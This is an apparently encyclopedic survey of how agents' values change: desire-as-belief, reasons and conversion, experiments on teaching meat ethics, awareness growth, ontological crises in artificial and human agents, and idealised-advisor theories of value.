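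A well-informed friend now tells her that the canteen will stop serving meat, or that it would be good if it did, or both. This rules out only the combination in which both are false, and the probability of each of the other three rises to ⅓. Stopping is good in two of the three, so by the thesis her desire rises to ⅔. The canteen also stops in two of the three, but stopping is good in only one of those. If she then reads on the door that the canteen has stopped serving meat, her probability that this is good falls to ½, and by the thesis her desire must fall with it, which violates invariance.

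Lewis concluded that the thesis is false because he was unwilling to give up Bayesian updating. Weakening the thesis does not help much. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out that the two probabilities can differ greatly in either direction, so the proof also works against a version in which desire only roughly matches belief, or is proportional to it.

The result, if sound, is awkward for people who reject objective goodness as well as for those who believe in it. Bradley and Stefánsson note that A° can equally mean that A would satisfy the agent's own considered desires. Many people who think value depends on what someone wants would also like to say that a rational agent wants things to the extent that she expects them to satisfy her.

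### Ways around the proof

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, reduce the dispute to three claims that cannot all be true:

- An agent's desire for A always equals her belief that A is good.
- Learning that A is true never changes her desire for A.
- The truth of A is sometimes evidence about whether A is good.

Humeans reject the first claim. Someone who wants to keep it has to reject one of the others.

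Bradley and List reject the third by separating questions of fact from questions of value. They describe each possible world by a pair of states, one containing all its non-evaluative facts and the other all the facts about what is good. The probability of a world is the product of the two states' probabilities. Learning a non-evaluative fact then never changes an agent's beliefs about what is good, and the proof fails for the propositions that matter. The friend's remark to Clara would not count as a non-evaluative fact, because it concerns both the canteen's plans and how good they are.

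This defence of the thesis sharply limits how far understanding the world can change values. Bradley and List think the thesis is most defensible when A describes a world's non-evaluative facts completely. In that version, nothing Clara learns about how farms keep hens can change how good she thinks each completely described world is. What she learns changes only her beliefs about which of these worlds she lives in, and so only her derived preferences. Her fundamental preferences could still change, but only through evidence about goodness itself, such as a moral argument.

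Rejecting invariance causes fewer problems. Bradley and List describe a poor sprinter who is good at the high jump and would therefore prefer athletic excellence to depend more on jumping. If she learned that she would do well in the 100 metres, she might prefer it to depend more on sprinting. Invariance also conflicts with Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis was using, because in that theory good news stops being desirable once the agent is certain of it. Bradley and Stefánsson add that economists measure how much people want something by what they would give up for it, and nobody would give up anything to bring about what has already happened.

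Lewis argued for invariance on the grounds that a fully specified possibility includes the truth about what is good in it, so an agent can evaluate it without consulting her own opinions. He accepted that this would commit him to valuing highly a hypothetical case in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to be in agony. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such a possibility would also have to specify whether it is itself good, and that believers in the thesis need not accept propositions that evaluate themselves. They also argue that giving up invariance does not make goodness depend on what anyone expects, because learning shifts the zero point from which desirability is measured but can leave the ranking of worlds unchanged.

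They nevertheless reject the simple thesis, for a different reason. Suppose you are out sailing when two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are nearly certain that saving Ann would be good, and just as certain about Bob, so by the thesis your desire to save each is close to 1. You want to save both about twice as much as you want to save either one. But the thesis would then require a probability close to 2 that saving both would be good, and no probability can exceed 1. The example shows that goodness must come in degrees, whether or not Lewis's proof works.

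Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed a thesis that allows for this. He says a rational person wants something as much as she expects it to be good, averaging over how good it might be. He shows that this is consistent with decision theory and thinks that Humeans and their opponents should both accept it, so accepting it doesn't settle their dispute. If what is good for Clara depends on what she already wants, her expectations of goodness will follow her desires instead of guiding them.

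Another response, from the philosopher Huw Price, keeps invariance by making the belief conditional. An agent's desire for A equals her probability that A is good given that A is true:

v(A) = p(A° | A)

Learning A makes no difference to this quantity, because it already supposes that A is true. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, explains that Lewis answered that the formula amounts to measuring everything by its chance of leading to a single objective good. Two rational people with the same beliefs would then have to want the same things, however different their characters. Campbell thinks Price can avoid this by letting each agent have her own standard. But if two people can share all their beliefs and still use different standards, a standard looks very much like what Humeans call a fundamental desire.

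Campbell also argues that Lewis's proof begs the question. If the desire-as-belief thesis is true, he claims, the probability of A° is already a probability conditional on A, so Clara could not have spread her beliefs evenly over the four combinations. Lewis might have answered with his earlier argument that no proposition can have a probability that always matches a conditional one. Campbell replies that this would be a different argument against the thesis, one that rests on disputed results.

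Hájek and Pettit dispute the assumption that "A is good" expresses the same proposition whatever the agent's state of mind. On some theories, when Clara calls a thing good, she means that she approves of it. What she means can then change as her attitudes do, and Lewis's proof fails because it tracks the probability of one fixed proposition. But these theories make moral disagreement hard to explain. If Clara says that eating meat is bad and her father says that it isn't, each is only reporting an attitude, and both reports can be true. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume their minds work alike can still take such a difference as a sign that one of them has made a mistake.

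If "this is good" means "I approve of this", evidence that something is good is evidence about an attitude the agent already has. Clara might discover from such evidence that she cares about hens, but that would not explain why she began to care. Hájek and Pettit have a more promising version for "right", on which the right act is the one that leads to the most good by the agent's own estimate. This version lets "good" keep a fixed meaning. But learning about an act's consequences can change how much the agent wants to do it, and need not change what she wants for its own sake.

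### Reasons, deliberation and conversion

In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could come to be motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from motivations she already has. He called such reasons internal. Her existing motivations include her loyalties, projects and habits of emotional response as well as her desires in the narrow sense.

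In Williams's best-known example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. His desire and belief explain why he would mix the liquid with tonic and drink it. But Williams holds that he has no reason to do so, because sound deliberation would correct the false belief. He would then stop wanting this drink but still want gin, so the correction changes only a derived preference.

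For Williams, deliberation includes more than correcting factual errors and finding means to ends. It includes deciding what would make an evening entertaining, fitting several projects into one life, and weighing them against each other. It also includes imagining what something would really be like, which can destroy an old desire or create a new one. Clara might picture a hen's life in a cage and begin to mind it, even though none of her earlier desires logically committed her to minding it. Williams can therefore allow more than the fourth step of the Humean argument does. He also thought it impossible to say exactly where deliberation ends and inspiration begins, so his condition is hard to apply to a case like Clara's.

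Williams still required deliberation to start from the person's existing motivations. He took an example from a story by Henry James, in which Owen Wingrave's family tell him that he has a reason to join the army because his forefathers were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams concluded that the family's claim is false if nothing Owen cares about could lead him, through deliberation, to enlist. They are claiming an external reason, one that applies to Owen whatever his motivations. Williams could not see how thinking correctly might bring Owen to be moved by such a reason, since he would have to start from motivations he already has.

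John McDowell argued in *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995) that a person can come to see a reason correctly without reasoning his way to it. People usually learn to recognise certain reasons through a good upbringing, which does not work by deriving new motivations from a child's old ones. An adult who missed that upbringing may not be persuadable by argument and may need something more like a conversion. Afterwards he sees a reason that, in McDowell's view, he had all along.

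McDowell's reply shows that Williams was wrong to assume that people can reach every new insight into reasons by deliberating. But a person can also come out of indoctrination convinced that he finally sees things as they are. His later approval does not show whether he gained insight or was indoctrinated, so McDowell needs an independent account of what it is to see a reason correctly. Either way, the person's fundamental values have changed, so even a conversion for the better is drift in the neutral sense.

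### Experiments on teaching meat ethics

Experiments can test whether moral arguments change what people do. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment that preceded the one with 730 students. Beforehand, Cokelet and Singer expected students who studied the ethics of eating meat to buy less of it, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change because his earlier research had found that professional ethicists behave no better than other professors.

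They enrolled 1,332 students from four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half were in discussion groups on the ethics of eating meat and the rest in groups on charitable giving. The meat group read the same article by the philosopher James Rachels as in the later experiment and discussed it for fifty minutes, but received only a link to the film. Rachels argues that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify causing the suffering involved in producing it. About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

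The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from 495 of the students. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99 to leave out most snacks. The table shows the share of these purchases that contained meat, in this experiment and in the later replication.

| Experiment | Taught meat ethics: before | Taught meat ethics: after | Comparison group: before | Comparison group: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
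| First | 52% | 45% | 52% | 52% |
| Replication | 51% | 42% | 52% | 53% |

The first experiment had several weaknesses. Students were not fully randomised, and all the teaching assistants who led the meat groups were vegetarians. Students redeemed only a third of the $10 campus restaurant vouchers they were given, and in each group 10% of those who used one chose a vegetarian or vegan meal. In the replication, Schwitzgebel and colleagues registered their main tests in advance and used mostly non-vegetarian assistants. Meat purchases fell by a similar amount whether or not the assistant ate meat. The replication makes it less likely that the first result was due to chance or to the assistants' example.

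The replication was also meant to separate the effect of the film from that of reading and discussion. The film made no detectable difference to opinions. Afterwards, 51% of students who saw it and 56% of those who didn't agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical. Meat's share of all purchases fell from 30% to 21% among students who saw the film and from 30% to 25% among those who didn't. This difference is weak evidence that the film added anything, because so few students had usable receipts that the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting an effect as small as the first study's.

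Few students changed in the way that McDowell's talk of conversion might suggest. In the first experiment, 133 students made at least five of the larger purchases after the class. Schwitzgebel and colleagues found that only two of them were clearly vegetarian, and one of those two had bought no meat before the class either. Meat purchases fell because many students each bought somewhat less. The fall lasted at least several weeks, but a similar study that Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe gives reason to doubt that such effects are permanent. In that study, Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante followed 215 economics students for a year. Meat's share of lunches and dinners dropped from about 58% to 54% after a class on climate and health, then returned to roughly its old level.

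Results elsewhere vary widely. In *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, Green, Smith and Mathur (2025) found an average effect of only 0.07 standard deviations across 41 randomised studies. *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption* (2025) reports a British experiment in which 72.7% of students who watched a video about the environment chose vegetarian or vegan meals, compared with 29.4% of a control group.

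Like Clara's change of diet, these effects don't show whether anyone's fundamental values changed. The economics students, for example, may simply have learned that eating less meat would be good for their health.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that a class on meat ethics might change students in several ways. A student might form a new belief about whether eating meat is wrong. One who had believed for years that it was wrong might make a definite plan to order the vegetarian option the next day. Another might find ham less appealing without forming any new belief or plan. The discussion might also make vegetarianism seem more normal. As in the replication, opinion about factory-farmed meat was only weakly correlated with purchases after the class (−0.13), and stated plans to avoid it were only slightly more strongly correlated (−0.22). These figures make it doubtful that new moral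 beliefs account for the whole drop in purchases.

Rachels's argument might also persuade a student by appealing to something she already cared about, such as not causing suffering for trivial reasons. Humeans and anti-Humeans would then predict the same change in what she buys. A Humean would have more trouble explaining a student who had cared about neither animals nor doing what is right, but who came to care about animals because she judged their suffering to be bad. The researchers asked students about their moral opinions and plans, but not about what they cared about for its own sake, so they could not have identified such a student.

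## Values stated in concepts that are later replaced

A student can't come to care about hens without some idea of what a hen is. Cadilhac, Asher, Lascarides and colleagues (2015), in a paper on formal models also titled *Preference Change*, state the general condition that nobody can desire something they have no concept of. In both Bradley's equations and the dispute over Hume, the agent's concepts stay the same. Clara may learn which farms supply her canteen, or start to mind what happens on them, but she thinks in terms of hens, farms and suffering throughout.

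In a formal model, an agent's concepts determine the domain of her utility function, the set of outcomes that have numbers. Suppose Clara's function again gives 10 to chicken that lived well, −10 to chicken that suffered and 4 to lentils. It has no number for cultivated chicken, meat grown from cells in a tank, because she has never heard of it. When she hears of it, the domain gains this outcome and keeps the old ones.

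A neuroscientist might also convince Clara that "suffering" lumps together several processes that can occur separately, and that hens have only some of them. The domain would then lose outcomes such as "the bird suffered", which would no longer describe anything in her picture of the world, so she couldn't simply look up the number she had assigned to it.

### Possibilities added to old ones

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010) illustrates awareness growth, the discovery of new possibilities, with the example of Columbus. He could weigh up drowning, turning back or reaching India, but not finding a continent unknown to Europeans. Ordinary Bayesian learning can't describe what happened to him, because it rules possibilities out and shares their probability among the rest, but has no step for adding new ones.

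Karni and Vierø construct the possibilities from acts and consequences. A state of the world specifies which consequence each available act would have, so two acts and two consequences make 2² = 4 states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9 states, including the original four. If she instead discovers a third act, there are 2³ = 8 states, because each original state splits in two, one for each consequence the new act could have.

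Their rule for revising beliefs is that the ratios between old probabilities stay the same. If π is the agent's probability function before a new consequence comes to light and π* is the one afterwards, then for any two old states s and s′ that she thought possible,

π*(s) / π*(s′) = π(s) / π(s′)

Suppose a restaurant near Clara's campus buys all its chicken from one supplier. She thinks there is a 75% chance that the supplier is a free-range farm and a 25% chance that it is a factory farm. Then she hears about cultivated chicken and thinks there is a 20% chance that the restaurant serves it. She has to divide the remaining 80% three to one, as before, so she gives 60% to the free-range farm and 20% to the factory farm. If she later finds out that the restaurant doesn't serve cultivated chicken, ordinary Bayesian updating takes her back to 75% and 25%. The rule is called "reverse Bayesianism"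 because it is Bayesian updating run backwards.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from the assumption that if two acts have the same consequence in every new state, the agent's preference between them should depend only on the old states and stay as it was. The assumption is plausible as long as the new possibility has no bearing on which of the old ones is true.

Becoming aware of a new possibility often changes how likely the old ones seem relative to each other. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* describes someone who sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when the partner claimed to be working late. They conclude that the two are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then somebody suggests that the pair may be planning a surprise birthday party. The person had never considered this, and doing so makes an affair less likely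 relative to a warm friendship, a change nobody would call irrational.

One could defend the rule by dividing the episode into two steps. First the new possibility comes to mind without changing the ratios, and then the person learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens at the supposed second step for the person to learn from. They allow that the rule may be right in the restricted settings its defenders modeled.

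Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, uses two cases with the same formal structure to argue that the problem is deeper. In the first, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear singing in the shower. You give each man a probability of 0.5 of being the singer, so you also give a probability of 0.5 that the singer is a tenant. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. A natural revision is 0.4 for the landlord, 0.4 for Bob and 0.2 for the other tenant, which raises the probability that the singer is a tenant to 0.6.

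In the other case, you give 0.5 each to heads and tails on a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then become aware that some coins have Stonehenge on that side. The natural revision leaves heads and tails at 0.5 and takes the probability of Stonehenge entirely from the lion. The ratio that should stay the same is therefore heads to tails in the coin case, but landlord to Bob in the flat case. Because your initial probabilities were the same in both cases, no rule based only on them can produce both answers.

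Mahtani's explanation is that you had attitudes towards the new possibilities before you consciously considered them. If you are visiting what looks like communal accommodation for the first time, learning that there is another tenant will hardly surprise you. If you know the flat well and nobody has ever mentioned a third person, it will astonish you. Your earlier state of mind must have differed between the two cases, even though you hadn't thought of another tenant in either.

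In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds that theorists need an account of how an agent revises her set of possibilities before they can say how her beliefs should extend to the revised set. Steele and Stefánsson are more pessimistic in *Beyond Uncertainty*, concluding that "more or less anything goes" when unexpected awareness growth changes someone's beliefs.

### How much a new possibility is worth

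Even if the reverse Bayesian rule were beyond dispute, it would concern only probabilities. Karni and Vierø also prove that the agent's new utility function extends her old one, so every old consequence keeps its utility. The new consequence can have any utility.

At the restaurant, this missing number decides what Clara eats. Before she heard of cultivated chicken, the expected utility of ordering chicken was 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−10) = 5, which beat lentils at 4. Writing u for the utility of a cultivated chicken dinner, the expected utility of ordering chicken is now

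0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) + 0.2 × u = 4 + 0.2u

She orders chicken if u is above zero and lentils if it is below. If she thinks meat from a tank is as good as meat from a happy bird, u is 10 and chicken scores 6. If the idea disgusts her, u might be −10 and chicken scores 2. Neither value of u conflicts with her earlier preferences.

Economists have long complained about this gap. Karni and Vierø quote Kelvin Lancaster, who objected in 1966 that, under the standard theory, even someone who knew all of a consumer's preferences among existing goods could predict nothing about her preferences once a new good arrives. He called a theory with this feature "remarkably empty".

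Dietrich and List's idea that people want things for their properties would partly fill the gap. If only taste and suffering motivate Clara when she chooses dinner, and cultivated chicken tastes like chicken and hurts no bird, then her weighing relation already ranks it at the top. She would form a new preference for it from values she already held. But a new thing can also have new properties. Clara has never had to consider whether it matters that her meat was once part of a living animal, because all the meat she knew of was. She may be disposed to find the tank repellent, much as Mahtani's visitor is disposed to be surprised. This raises the same question that Dietrich and List's model left open, whether such a disposition is a value she already held.

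An agent can also expect to discover things she can't yet imagine. Karni and Vierø (2016) model such an agent by giving a utility to the unknown consequences. According to Steele and Stefánsson, Karni and Vierø take this utility to reflect how much the agent likes being surprised. Steele and Stefánsson think it can reflect other things too. They tentatively favour a norm that someone who expects her awareness to grow should already have the preferences she predicts she will have afterwards, provided that nothing else, such as a mind-altering drug, interferes with her thinking. If Clara predicts that she will prefer the chef's unnamed special to lentils once she knows what it is, she should prefer it now. The norm doesn't tell her what to prefer when she finds out what the special is. Steele and Stefánsson explicitly take an agent's basic values as given.

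Karni and Vierø's guarantee that old consequences keep their utilities is also less secure than it looks, because it follows from their assumption that the agent's ranking of gambles over old consequences does not change as her awareness grows. Cadilhac and colleagues describe someone who prefers fish to soup and has never heard of turmeric. She eats a delicious soup, asks what is in it and learns that it contains turmeric. She now prefers soup with turmeric to fish, whether or not the fish has turmeric. Cadilhac and colleagues conclude that she has revised her old intrinsic preferences as well as adding new ones, since she used to rank every meal of fish above every meal of soup.

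The case can be described at least as well by saying that "soup" was a coarse outcome covering soups with and without turmeric, which she couldn't tell apart in thought. She still prefers fish to all the soups she had in mind before. On this description, the discovery has split an old category without reversing any preference between two fully specified meals.

Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, models such splitting and merging as well as simple additions. His rule for utilities covers only outcomes that survive the change in the same form, not those that were split or merged. The surviving outcomes' utilities may be rescaled from U to aU + b, with a greater than zero, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Dietrich gives an example in which the agent comes to divide the world into outcomes so differently that none of the old ones survives, so the rule doesn't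 apply to any of them. Clara would be in this position if the neuroscientist persuaded her to give up "suffering" as a category.

### De Blanc's procedure for translating a utility function

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its values are stated in concepts that its new model of the world no longer contains. The term comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which uses "ontology" to mean the agent's model of its environment, including the kinds of things in it. De Blanc imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility depends on temperature, which depends on how atoms move. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all.

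A designer could avoid the problem by defining utility over the agent's sensory inputs, whose definition stays the same whatever the agent believes about the world. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about what the agent does to the world, and the agent might learn to manipulate a signal that only stands in for success. Most human values also seem to concern the world. For example, someone who wants her friends to be happy would not be satisfied with a convincing illusion that they are.

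De Blanc therefore looks for a systematic way to carry a utility function from an old model, O₀, to a new one, O₁. He considers only models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the world moves to its next state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Another table, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state.

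The translation uses a map φ from new states to old ones. For each new state s, φ gives the probability that s corresponds to each old state t. The new utility of s is the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) × U₀(t)

To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, and chooses the pair that makes each model the best possible simulation of the other. One should be able to start from a new state, translate it into the old model, predict there what an action will do, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts. The two models should also agree about what the agent will observe. The maps are the ones that minimise the total mismatch:

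Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, summed over the states.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It believes that the corridor has four locations and wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five. De Blanc ran a simple search program ten times from random starting points, and the best map it found was this:

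| New location | Old location 1 | Old location 2 | Old location 3 | Old location 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The right end of the new corridor corresponds to the right end of the old one, so it gets a utility of 1 and every other location gets 0. The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as almost anyone would expect.

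A goal of standing at old location 2 would have caused more trouble. De Blanc's formula would give new location 2 a utility of 1 and new location 3 about 0.5. But old location 2 was both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the longer corridor, location 2 fits the first description and location 3 the second. An agent that cared about being near the left end should assign no utility to location 3, while one that cared about its distance from the right end should assign all of it there. These two goals were equivalent in the old model, just as "Bob" and "a tenant" were equivalent for Mahtani's visitor until another tenant was possible.

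The procedure doesn't distinguish between the two goals, because it matches states by how they behave and how they look to the agent, and the quantity it minimises doesn't include the utility function. De Blanc's own goal is open to the same question. The old right end was three steps from the left end, as is location 4 in the new corridor. He mentions that answer and finds it a bit of a stretch. That seems right, but it is his judgement and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

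De Blanc acknowledges that his method is ad hoc, applies only to a certain class of models, and requires too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions do not change. He wanted to encourage further work on the problem, and he suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their own pictures of the world change.

### Ontological crises in human beings

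Wei Dai took up that suggestion in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Dai imagines a household robot that collects spare change. Its model of the world contains coins, sofas and people, and its utility function takes these as inputs. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function can't process the new inputs, and the robot crashes.

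Dai thinks that people resemble this robot. In everyday life they divide the world into themselves, other people and mere matter, and they treat pain as a label attached to a person. Someone who thinks this way can be selfish just by treating whatever is labeled "self" differently from everything else. Physics contains no such labels, so an agent that thought only in terms of particles would need a detailed description of which particles it was made of before it could be selfish.

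People who learn physics don't crash, however. According to Dai, they keep their everyday picture of the world and the values that go with it, and use physics only for certain problems. They can build a microwave oven without deciding which arrangements of particles count as pain. Dai doubts this would still work if minds could be copied or merged, because the everyday picture doesn't account for two equally good copies of one person.

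Benson-Tilsen also doubts the standard example. He thinks that learning quantum mechanics is not much of an ontological shift for most people. Of the four kinds of novelty he distinguishes, it is closest to the kind that forms a new system alongside the rest of the mind. Intuitive physics, Newton's mechanics, relativity and quantum mechanics are each tightly organised internally but only loosely connected with one another. Each remains in use for its own purposes, so a physicist who works with wave functions still thinks of her keys as solid objects in definite places when she looks for them.

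Learning a theory is different from replacing one's concepts with it. As one reader told Dai, learning that apples are made of atoms doesn't make them harder to eat. De Blanc's agent has a crisis because De Blanc stipulates that the new model replaces the old one. People may integrate a new theory poorly, and then it doesn't threaten the concepts they use to state their values.

But the old concepts can also fail for reasons outside physics. When someone in the same discussion asked for a practical case in which morality runs into this problem, another participant asked when a foetus becomes capable of feeling pain that matters morally, and whether animals are capable of it. Clara's hens are an example. If she thinks of pain as something a creature either has or lacks, and hens turn out to have several separate capacities instead, she can't treat the biology as separate from her values, because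 it bears directly on what she should order for lunch.

### Translation, succession and loss

When an agent gives up the concept in which she stated a value, she may translate the value by finding something in the new picture that plays the same role. She then goes on valuing the same thing under a better description, and her fundamental values have not changed. De Blanc's thermostat-like agent could plausibly do this, because temperature is still a useful concept in quantum physics, which also explains why thermometers work. Another of Dai's readers argued that such translations always exist in principle. On this argument, a definite process leads from the world to a person's everyday picture of it, and another leads from that picture to her value judgements. Together, these processes already attach values to the world itself, however physics describes it.

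The reader's argument works well for familiar situations, but it needs a definite answer from the everyday picture, and in hard cases the picture doesn't give one. Another reader pointed out that countless translations would have the robot collect coins in an ordinary house and would differ only in situations it had never met. If nothing in the agent's old values favours one translation, she has to choose a successor to the old value. Even if the successor closely resembles the old value, the choice adds something new, so the change is a form of drift.

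The agent may also find no successor concept worth choosing, and so lose the value. Dai takes this possibility seriously because many people dislike moral arbitrariness and would not accept a successor picked at random. Evolution may also have assembled our everyday picture of the world so untidily that there is no principled way to translate it into the new one.

It is hard to judge between these accounts using the stock examples. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, remarks that people discussing such crises typically choose cases where it seems fairly obvious how a human would want to resolve them. The corridor and the temperature of a room are two such cases.

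LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* page gives the loss of religious faith as a clear human example. A believer's goals come from a particular view of the world, and when that view collapses, the goals can seem obsolete or even meaningless. The person then has to rebuild their preferences to fit the new view. Dai disagrees, arguing that this is at most a mild crisis, because a world of gods, oneself, other people and matter is very similar to the same world without the gods. Almost all the concepts in which believers state their values are still available to them after they lose their faith.

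Whether she can still use her values depends on which one was fundamental. If she wanted to obey God because she wanted to do good, she loses only a derived preference, since she no longer thinks God can tell her what is good. If she wanted to do good because she wanted to obey God, her fundamental value still makes sense, because she understands what obeying God would be. But it no longer ranks acts, since every act obeys God equally if there are no commands. The robot's function crashes because it can't process its inputs, whereas hers works but gives every act the same number.

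A reader raised a version of this objection with Dai. If someone ranks God's displeasure above all other evils and then stops believing in God, the only things left for her to care about are those she used to ignore. Dai doubted that anyone has such values, because religious people often disobey what they believe are God's commands.

The arithmetic also counts against it. Suppose a believer cares only about obedience and comes to think there is a 1% chance that God exists. If keeping the Sabbath has a utility of 10 if God exists and 0 otherwise, its expected utility is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which is still more than the 0 for working. She would live as devoutly as before. Anyone who loses most of her faith and starts working at weekends must therefore have cared about something besides obedience. So a believer's life can change a great deal when she loses her faith, as LessWrong's page describes,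 while most of her fundamental values remain, with different weights in practice. One of Dai's readers reported something similar about losing the belief that the universe has a meaning. He was depressed for about two weeks, then concluded that he cared about things because he was built to care, and found that he loved life more than before. This is only one man's account, but the values he describes survived the loss of a belief he had thought they depended on.

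The concept of oneself is a harder test. In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that personal identity is not what matters in survival. People tend to assume that whether some future person will be *them* is a deep fact beyond the facts about bodies, brains and mental life, and that the question must have a yes-or-no answer. Parfit denied that there is any such further fact. In his best-known case, surgeons transplant the two halves of a person's brain into two different bodies, and both patients wake up with the person's memories and character. The original person can't be identical to both, because they are two people, and there is no reason to pick one of them. Yet it would be strange to consider this as bad as death, since the person would have counted as surviving if only one transplant had succeeded. Parfit concluded that what matters is the psychological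 continuity and connectedness between a person now and a future person, which he called relation R.

Suppose Clara gives a utility of 10 to being alive next year and 0 to being dead. If she is about to divide, and neither resulting person will be her, her old function gives division a 0, the same as death. If she translates "I will be alive" as "someone will be R-related to me", division is worth at least 10. But her old values don't settle whether two such people are worth 10, 20 or something in between, because every case she had considered before involved exactly one future person, who was both identical and R-related to her. Division is the only case in which someone is R-related to her without being her.

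Parfit saw that accepting his view does not settle what to care about. One could hold that relation R gives people a reason for special concern about their own futures, which translates the old value into new terms. Or one could hold that only the deep further fact would have given them such a reason, so without it they have none and the old value is lost. Parfit thought both positions were defensible.

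Parfit's own concerns shifted when he stopped believing in a deep fact about personal identity. He wrote that he had come to care less about the rest of his life and more about the lives of others, and that he found this liberating. A person who cares about her own future for its own sake doesn't usually derive that concern from a theory of what a self is. The theory is built into the concept "me", which she uses to state the value. When she gives up the theory, she has no neutral way to state what she valued before, so the line between changing her beliefs and changing her values is no longer sharp. Parfit also expected that at some level he would always doubt his own conclusion, so even he may have kept the old picture of himself alongside the new one.

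## Values corrected by reflection and full information

One could call Parfit's change of concern a correction, because it came from giving up a belief he thought was false. Several philosophers apply this idea to values in general. They hold that a person can be wrong about what to value, and that the standard is what she would value if she knew more and thought more clearly. If this standard stays the same while she learns, a change that brings her closer to it might not count as drift.

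### Four accounts of the idealised agent

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed a test for individual desires. A person repeatedly brings to mind the facts that bear on what she wants, as vividly as she can and at moments when it matters. Brandt called this "cognitive psychotherapy". It uses only facts and logic, with no rewards, threats or pressure from a therapist. A desire is rational if it would survive this process, and irrational otherwise. Suppose Clara can't stand lentils because she once caught a stomach bug on a day she ate lentil soup. Her aversion is irrational by Brandt's test if it would fade once she had reminded herself often enough that a virus made her ill.

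The philosopher Adrian Piper, in the *Brandt's Instrumentalism* chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, objects that this is a kind of conditioning. It may separate healthy desires from unhealthy ones, but a desire that fades under repetition was not necessarily changed by a reason. Stubborn desires also pass the test too easily, because Brandt counted a desire as irrational "only to the extent that repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it". Clara's aversion would therefore pass if it were too deep-seated to fade, even though it began with the same stomach bug.

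Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, replaces the treatment with advice from an idealized version of the person. This version, A+, is the person A with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of imagination and faultless reasoning about means to ends. On Railton's account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to find himself in A's position.

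In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels wretched and longs for a glass of milk because it is familiar. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead, even though he also knows Lonnie wouldn't enjoy them much. Tad, another traveller in the same state, wants clear fluids, drinks them and recovers. Railton thinks the contrast shows that interests of this kind are real, because they help explain why Tad perks up and Lonnie stays listless.

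It matters that A+ advises A rather than choosing for himself. A+ already knows everything, so he presumably has no wish to learn more, but he may well want A to.

Lewis rejected the thesis that desires are beliefs about what is good, but he thought that value depends on what people would want. In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. By "valuing" a thing he meant wanting to want it, and he took conditions to be ideal when a person imagines the thing as fully as possible. If Clara craves chicken whenever she smells a roast but wishes she didn't, then on Lewis's account she doesn't value eating chicken. He allowed that "we" might mean only people like the speaker.

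Michael Smith's account in *The Moral Problem* (1994) is the most demanding. Overton (1996), reviewing a related paper, explains that Smith sees a link of meaning between an act's being desirable and the agent's desiring it if she were fully rational. Smith distinguishes treating the fully rational self as an example from treating it as an adviser, and like Railton he prefers the adviser (*Ethics and the A Priori*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). But he also holds that all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) argues that Smith justifies neither his confidence in this convergence nor his claim that there can be no reasons for action without it. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says the book was wrong about how reasoning can criticise a desire for something for its own sake.

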